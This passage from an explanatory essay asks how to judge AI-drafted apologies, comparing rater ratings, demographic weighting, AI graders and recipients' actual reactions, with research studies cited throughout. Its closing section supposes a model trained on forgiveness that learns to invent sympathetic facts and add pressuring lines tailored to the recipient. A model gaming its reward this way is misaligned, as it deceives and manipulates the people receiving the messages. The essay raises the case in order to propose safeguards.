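Across all six people, ratings and changes have a correlation of 0.45, slightly higher than the figure in the meta-analysis. Among the viewers of either message alone, the correlation is perfect. But message 1 has the higher average rating even though message 2 has the larger effect, so an agency that trusted the ratings would broadcast the less effective message.

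This could easily happen. Perhaps Chloe and Femi were already thinking about giving up smoking, so they liked whatever they saw and were ready to act on it. That would produce a correlation between rating and change for any message. Message 1 might be beautifully filmed, which raises everyone's rating by a point without changing how much they smoke. Message 2 might be plain but give the number of a helpline.

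The same problem arises in studies of apologies. If a developer finds that recipients who rate an apology as warm are more forgiving, the reason may be that good-natured recipients do both. To learn whether warmer drafts win more forgiveness, the developer has to randomly give some recipients draft A and others draft B, then see which group forgives more. Data from a thousand recipients of the same draft couldn't answer that question, however strong the correlation between warmth ratings and forgiveness.

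*Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe, 2018) examined 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had reported both how persuasive people thought each message was and how persuasive it turned out to be. The message with the better ratings was the more persuasive one in 58 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If we treat the pairs as independent, the margin of error puts the true rate between about 50 and 66 percent, so the ratings may have helped modestly or hardly at all.

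We can put this on the same scale as the meta-analysis. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 *across messages* would mean that the better-rated message in a random pair works better about 63 percent of the time. A success rate of 58 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

### In defense of the ratings

Joseph Cappella answered O'Keefe the same year, and in his article's title he called perceived effectiveness a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Several good arguments support this view.

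One is that 58 percent understates how good the ratings are, because the studies that measured actual effects made mistakes too. Two versions of an advertisement often differ only slightly in their effect, and an experiment with a few hundred people can easily put them in the wrong order. Suppose that the ratings identify the truly better message 70 percent of the time, that the experiments also do so 70 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

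> 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

O'Keefe's figure of 58 percent would result if the ratings and the experiments were each right 70 percent of the time. It would also result if the experiments were right 90 percent of the time and the ratings about 60 percent. We can't tell from the figure alone which of these is nearer the truth.

Agencies also usually choose among more than two messages. By the same calculation as for the 16 drafts, if ratings and effectiveness correlate at 0.25 across messages, the best-rated of 16 advertisements would be, on average, 0.44 standard deviations more effective than a typical one, which is a decent gain for a cheap survey.

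A third argument is that some questions work better than others. Campaign researchers now distinguish between asking whether a message is convincing or well made and asking whether it would discourage *you* from smoking. The second question might be a better guide because it is about the reader's own response. Similarly, a rater could be asked whether draft A sounds warm or how they would feel about Priya after reading it.

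The more recent *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship Between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness* (Haijing Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of advertisements that discourage teenagers from vaping. The researchers followed the teenagers over several weeks, and higher ratings of the advertisements went with less inclination to vape later. This addresses the complaint that people might just be reporting, at a single sitting, an attitude they already had. It doesn't fully resolve O'Keefe's objection, because teenagers who rate an advertisement highly may differ from those who don't. Random assignment wouldn't remove such a difference, because it only makes the groups who see different videos comparable.

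Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the table of six viewers, but they disagree about how often real messages behave like messages 1 and 2. That depends on whether the features that raise ratings, such as good filming, also change minds, which may vary by campaign.

### From advertisements to apologies

How much of this applies to Priya's message depends on what she wants from it. If she only wants Marcus to find it warm, his own rating of its warmth is very nearly the outcome. An anti-smoking campaign, by contrast, does not succeed if smokers find it convincing but keep smoking. The weak link that O'Keefe found therefore probably understates how useful recipients' ratings are for Priya's purpose. How well anyone else's ratings would do remains open.

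If Priya wants Marcus to forgive her and keep sharing his work with her, the comparison with campaigns is much closer. Draft A might be like the beautifully filmed advertisement, and draft B like the one with the helpline number. Marcus could honestly rate draft A as warmer and better written and still be more willing to rely on Priya after reading draft B, because in it she tells him that the figures are attached and that she will take the blame in front of the others.

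Unlike Priya, a campaign also has a large audience, so an agency can misjudge any one viewer and still choose the advertisement that works better on average.

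## Replacing or correcting the raters

A developer who doubts the raters can follow up with recipients, just as an agency that doubts its survey can run both advertisements and see which one works. Following up is the hardest of six possible remedies, but each of the other five corrects only some of the errors.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tell raters about the relationship and the events | Missing facts | Raters still aren't receiving the message |
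| Recruit raters who resemble the recipients | Unfamiliar norms, wrong mix of tastes | Individual taste |
| Weight groups of raters by their share of the audience | Wrong mix of tastes | Errors that all the groups share |
| Have an AI model play the recipient or grade the text | Cost and inconsistency of human raters | Any error in the ratings it learned to match |
| Rely on the user | Missing facts and private history | The user's blind spots and self-interest |
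| Measure recipients' reactions | The difference between rating and receiving | Polite answers and missing ones |

### Giving raters the facts

A developer can tell the rater, in a few lines on the screen, that Marcus is a peer, that he presented to the board, that nobody noticed the gaps, and that this is Priya's second missed deadline. Facts like these can change whether draft A or draft B is the right choice.

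Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested the idea with ordinary questions to chatbots, such as "Is coffee good for you?" AI models filled in the missing context with follow-up questions and answers, such as whether the person has high blood pressure. Three people then judged each pair of chatbot answers, choosing one or declaring a tie. The researchers measured agreement as the share of raters who sided with the majority. They compared three pairs of chatbots, and the last two columns show the results for one pair.

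| Who had the context | Agreement between raters | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66–71% | 40% | 49% |
| Raters only | 71–75% | 41% | 51% |
| Raters and chatbots | 74–76% | 53% | 33% |

Only one of the six increases in agreement was statistically significant. Three people picking at random among the two answers and a tie would score about 63 percent, so none of these figures is high.

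Giving the context to the raters alone barely changed which chatbot they preferred. Their preference reversed only when the chatbots had the context too, and the same happened with a second pair of chatbots. This suggests that Priya's facts would help more in her request than on the rater's screen. For training, the facts need to be in both places, because the reward model gets only the request and can't learn from a fact that only the rater knew.

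Raters who had the context also gave fewer reasons about style, tone or length. That is an improvement for a question about coffee, but tone is much of what raters of apologies should judge.

AI models invented the contexts, so no real person could say which answer served them better. The study therefore measured whether raters agreed, not whether they were right. Giving a rater full information also doesn't put them in Marcus's position, as the trust game with imagined apologies showed.

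### Recruiting raters who resemble the recipients

Developers could hire office workers to judge office e-mails and nurses to judge messages between nurses. This should help with norms that outsiders don't know. Matching raters by age, gender and race is easier, but it helped little when raters labeled the emotions in other people's posts.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that raters from the same demographic group agreed on what was offensive only slightly more often than raters from different groups. Overall, two raters agreed about 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and sharing a group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points. No single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people labeled the same text.

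Judging offensiveness is different from judging warmth, and people who share an office may have more in common than people who share an age group. But Marcus had to present without the figures, and even a rater from his office who shares his taste in e-mails did not.

### Weighting raters by the audience

If the pool of raters has the wrong mix of tastes, the developer doesn't have to hire a new one. They can predict how each kind of reader would choose, and then count each kind in proportion to its share of the audience:

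> audience's share for A = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …

Here *w* is a group's share of the audience, and *p* is the probability that a member of that group prefers draft A. The sentimental readers described earlier choose A 80 percent of the time and the brisk readers 30 percent, and a pool of mostly sentimental raters put A ahead. If sentimental readers are weighted at 20 percent and brisk readers at 80 percent, A's share of the choices falls to 40 percent and draft B wins, as it would among recipients. For a single recipient, *w* is the probability that the person belongs to each group. If Priya says in her request that Marcus can't stand gushing, the system might lower the probability that he is sentimental to 5 percent, and the probability that he prefers A would drop to about 33 percent.

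Weighting can't correct an error that both groups make. For an audience that is half sentimental and half brisk, the weighted sum gives A 55 percent. But if the share who prefer A is ten points lower in both groups when they receive the message than when they rate it, the true figure is 45 percent, and the system picks the wrong draft.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of social media comments, with five ratings per comment. They trained a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching people at random and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

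When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and this changed 14 percent of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. In Priya's case, a jury of five sentimental and seven brisk readers would narrowly favor draft A, but replacing one sentimental reader with a brisk one would change the decision to B. A developer who isn't sure who the audience is would learn how much that uncertainty matters.

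In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automated the choice of group. One model predicted which group a comment insulted, and another predicted how members of that group would rate it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. The first model named exactly the right groups 58 percent of the time. An insult usually contains some clue to its target, but "Dear Marcus" doesn't show whether Marcus is sentimental, so Priya would have to provide that information.

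Fleisig and colleagues also found that a developer may not need much personal information about raters. Three facts were enough to match the accuracy of a full demographic profile: a rater's race, the kinds of social media they use, and whether they think toxic comments are a problem. The last is an attitude, and the equivalent question for apologies might be whether raters mind colleagues getting emotional in e-mails. A developer could use the answers to recruit raters and weight their ratings.

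Later systems are more elaborate. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, divided their model into "experts", small networks that can specialize in different kinds of raters. For each prediction, the system selects two or three experts based on the text and who the rater is. It predicted ratings of toxic comments better than every rival system for every group. When the researchers compared results by gender and education, it merely tied with the best rivals on the politeness of POPQUORN's e-mails. They found that the design helps most when raters disagree a lot and each demographic group has supplied many ratings.

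Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, propose forming groups from the reasons that raters give, without using demographics. A program sorts the written reasons into clusters with similar themes, and the reward model learns separate scores for each cluster:

> probability that group *g* chooses A = logistic((*r*(A, *g*) − *r*(B, *g*)) / *u*(*g*))

The number *u*(*g*) reflects how uncertain the group's choices are, and a higher value pulls the prediction toward 50 percent. Because the formula includes *g*, the same request and drafts can receive different scores for different readers, which the standard reward model doesn't allow. One cluster might contain reasons like "sounds sincere", and another might contain reasons like "too much". But the method assigns a judgment to a cluster based on the reason given for it, and Marcus hasn't given a reason.

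### Why weighting suits audiences better than individuals

Wang and colleagues studied when demographic information improves predictions by having AI models predict whether raters would find a text offensive, with and without a description of each rater. The descriptions barely changed the accuracy of predictions about individuals. But when they averaged the predictions over everyone who had rated a text, the descriptions cut the squared error from 0.191 to about 0.13 for models without special training.

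Their explanation is statistical. A person's reaction combines the average reaction of people like them with a personal quirk. For the average of *n* people,

> expected squared error = error in predicting the average reaction + σ²/*n*

where σ² is the variance of the quirks. Demographic information can reduce only the first term. In this made-up example, it reduces that term from 0.03 to 0.02, and σ² is 0.20.

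| People averaged | Error without demographics | Error with demographics | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 29% |

The information is equally good in both rows, but Marcus's quirks hide its benefit in the first. Demographic weights could therefore improve a company-wide announcement but do little for Priya's apology.

Describing the rater also made the models better at estimating how people in general would react, which shouldn't depend on the rater, so not all of the improvement came from knowing how groups differ. Wang and colleagues found larger gains when models first had to reason about how a person's background might affect their reading and then make a prediction.

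### AI models in the recipient's place

A developer could also describe Marcus to an AI model and ask how he would take each draft. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether models can react as particular groups do. They collected 9,947 comments that 207 Reddit communities had made on news stories about COVID-19 in 2020. Two of Google's Gemini models then commented on the stories, first without knowing the community, then with its name, and finally with its name, its description and an instruction to reason about its values before commenting.

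Knowing the community helped the models match its general attitude and range of tones, but it helped much less with particular stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched a community's attitude to a story 59 percent of the time without the community's name, 63 percent with it, and 62 percent with the description and reasoning added. These figures are better than they look, because even the most popular real comment on each story matched only 68 percent of the time.

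Specific tones were harder to match. About 22 percent of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37 percent of those that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without information about the community. With the description and reasoning, that model's share also fell to 22 percent. But the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real ones on the same story fell from 36 to 31 percent, so it used the right amount of sarcasm but not in the right places. Adding the name also had uneven effects, improving Gemini 3.1 Pro's match on tone in 95 communities and worsening it in 75.

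Public comments on the news are very different from a private apology, and newer models may do better. But a model playing Marcus could make the same kind of error by matching his general briskness but failing to predict which brisk apology would annoy him.

Demographic profiles give a model even less information. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), an early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that mentioning a group in the prompt did not consistently improve predictions of how that group rated politeness and offensiveness.

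In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran a larger test of 23 open models on POPQUORN's e-mails and on social media posts and comments. When the models were given no profile, their scores were closest to those of White and college-educated raters, so a developer who replaces human raters with a model doesn't get a neutral judge.

The models also underrated the politeness of the e-mails, giving an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 from people. Adding a profile tended to raise the models' scores, bringing them closer to the human ones, but the increase often had little to do with the group in the profile. Asian raters gave slightly lower scores than average, yet models told to answer as an Asian person gave higher ones. Much of this improvement would be useless for preference training, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't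 change which of two messages scores higher.

Xu and colleagues had four AI models rate texts from the perspective of people with given profiles. For the e-mails, the best model missed real people's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Giving every e-mail the average score would have missed by only 0.85. The models also did worse than this baseline on snippets of conversation between doctors and patients, though the best one beat it on toxic comments. The comparison is a little harsh, because the models' scores tended to rise and fall with people's, while a baseline that gives every text the same score can't rank two drafts.

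### Checking a grader against the wrong people

Developers usually check an AI grader by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This can't reveal an error that the raters themselves make. Suppose that raters and recipients prefer different drafts in 30 of 100 pairs, and that a developer has two graders to choose from:

| Grader | Pairs on which it agrees with raters | Pairs on which it agrees with recipients |
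|---|---|---|
| Good imitator of raters | 90 | 66 |
| Perfect predictor of recipients | 70 | 100 |

The imitator scores 66 if its ten disagreements with the raters are spread evenly over the pairs. A developer who has only the middle column will choose the imitator and reject the grader that is always right about recipients. Training the imitator further to match the raters would raise its score in the last column to 70 at most.

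A more capable model doesn't solve this problem, because it can also become a better imitator. The developer lacks the last column and needs some judgments from recipients to fill it in.

### Asking Priya

Priya knows more about Marcus than any rater does, and the system can ask her. Malaviya and colleagues had a sensible rule that a follow-up question should be important and its answer should change the reply. "How old is Marcus?" probably fails that test, but "Did anyone notice the gaps?" passes because the answer determines whether draft B's last offer would help Marcus or expose him.

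The AI models in that study produced about nine questions per request, and people who checked a sample considered roughly three quarters of them important. Priya won't answer nine questions to get a six-line e-mail, so the system would have to pick the one or two most likely to change the draft. Even one good question, such as whether Marcus is a sentimental or a brisk reader, can help a lot.

Priya's edits to the system's draft provide more information. If she gets draft B and deletes the offer to tell everyone that the delay was her fault, the developer could treat her version as the winner of a preference comparison and train on it.

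But she could make the same edit because she knows that Marcus hates a fuss or because she doesn't want to look bad in front of her colleagues. If many users delete such offers to protect themselves, the model will learn to write apologies that require nothing of the sender, which recipients may value less. The system could ask why she made the change, though people don't always admit to protecting themselves.

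Priya sending the draft unedited is weaker evidence, since she may just be in a hurry. Even her honest opinion is only a prediction, and the e-mail senders and couples described earlier predicted poorly. Priya is still the best source for facts about the relationship, but she may not be much better than a stranger at judging how her own words will sound.

### Asking Marcus

The remaining remedy is to find out how recipients react. A developer could recruit pairs of colleagues and wait until one has to send the other a difficult message. The system would write two drafts, raters would choose between them, and the sender would receive one of them at random. A few days later, the developer would privately ask the recipient how they reacted to the message.

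With 200 recipients in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.2 standard deviations. That is precise enough to show whether the raters' favorites do much better with recipients, but the sample is too small to train a reward model, which may need hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Raters cost about a dollar per judgment, far less than recruiting pairs of colleagues and following them for months. Measuring recipients is therefore more realistic as a check on the other remedies than as a replacement for them.

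Sometimes a record of the recipients' own views already exists. Xu and colleagues used doctor-patient conversations from a medical study that also recorded the patients' views of how their doctors communicated. Hired raters had scored snippets of the same conversations. With records like these, researchers could compare the raters' scores with the patients' views directly, at least for whole conversations.

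There are two problems with having the system read Marcus's reply in Priya's inbox, even if that might seem easier. Marcus never agreed to help train an AI model, and the reply may not show what he feels. Vasquez, Santelli and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Role of Victim Embarrassment* that an apology can put people on the spot, and that some say they forgive just to end the awkwardness. They asked 78 students to imagine that a partner in an online study had gossiped about them. An apology raised the students' willingness to say "I forgive you" from 2.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. But when the gossip was embarrassing, the apology did not raise an indirect measure of forgiveness.

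The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The students only imagined the situation, and they were asked whether they would say the words "to simply escape the situation", which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The indirect measure was where they clicked when looking for the middle of a line, which some psychologists treat as a sign of wanting to approach something. *When Saying Sorry May Not Help* found a similar pattern for apologies that accompany a social rejection. People felt obliged to express forgiveness but did not feel significantly more forgiving.

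A recipient's later behavior is harder to fake than survey answers. In one laboratory experiment, an apology raised the forgiveness that participants reported, while compensation raised the number of tickets they gave to the person who had wronged them. If Marcus is similar, he might rate the heartfelt draft A higher in a survey but be more willing to share his work with Priya next month if he receives draft B, which offers to repair some of the damage. But behavior takes time to observe and has many other causes. For example, Marcus may keep working with Priya because his manager told him to.

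Surveys have problems too. If a developer asks Marcus about a message after he gets it, the question itself may reveal that AI helped write it, which could change his opinion. Recruiting people beforehand avoids the surprise, but if they know that some of their messages will be partly AI-written, they may read all of them more suspiciously. Some of the angriest recipients will ignore the survey, so the results will probably look too favorable.

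### When forgiveness becomes the target

Accurate measurements of how recipients react would also make it easier to train a model to manipulate them. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever the recipient forgives the sender. The model might learn to add a sentence like "My father was in the hospital that week" to apologies, whether or not it is true. Or it might learn to end with "I haven't slept since, please tell me we're okay", which makes it hard for Marcus to say no. Both tricks would raise measured forgiveness, and the reward model wouldn't detect the manipulation. A system with detailed information about Marcus could choose the trick that works best on him.

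Outside raters may be useful because they aren't under pressure themselves. In some of the experiments on forced apologies, observers objected to a forced apology that the actual recipients accepted. A rater who sees "please tell me we're okay" may likewise notice that the sentence pressures Marcus to reassure Priya, even if it works.

A developer can also choose a safer target. The survey could ask Marcus what Priya apologized for, what she offered to do, and whether he would mind learning how she wrote the message, instead of asking whether he forgave her. The first two questions test whether he understood the apology, and the third gives him a chance to object to the method. The system could also leave out any facts or feelings that Priya hasn't confirmed.

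A developer could also keep recipients' answers out of training and use them only to compare the cheaper remedies. It might train one model on ratings from people who had the facts, another on weighted ratings and a third on users' edits, then see which model's messages recipients like best. None of the models would train on Marcus's reactions, so they would have much less opportunity to learn what makes him give in.
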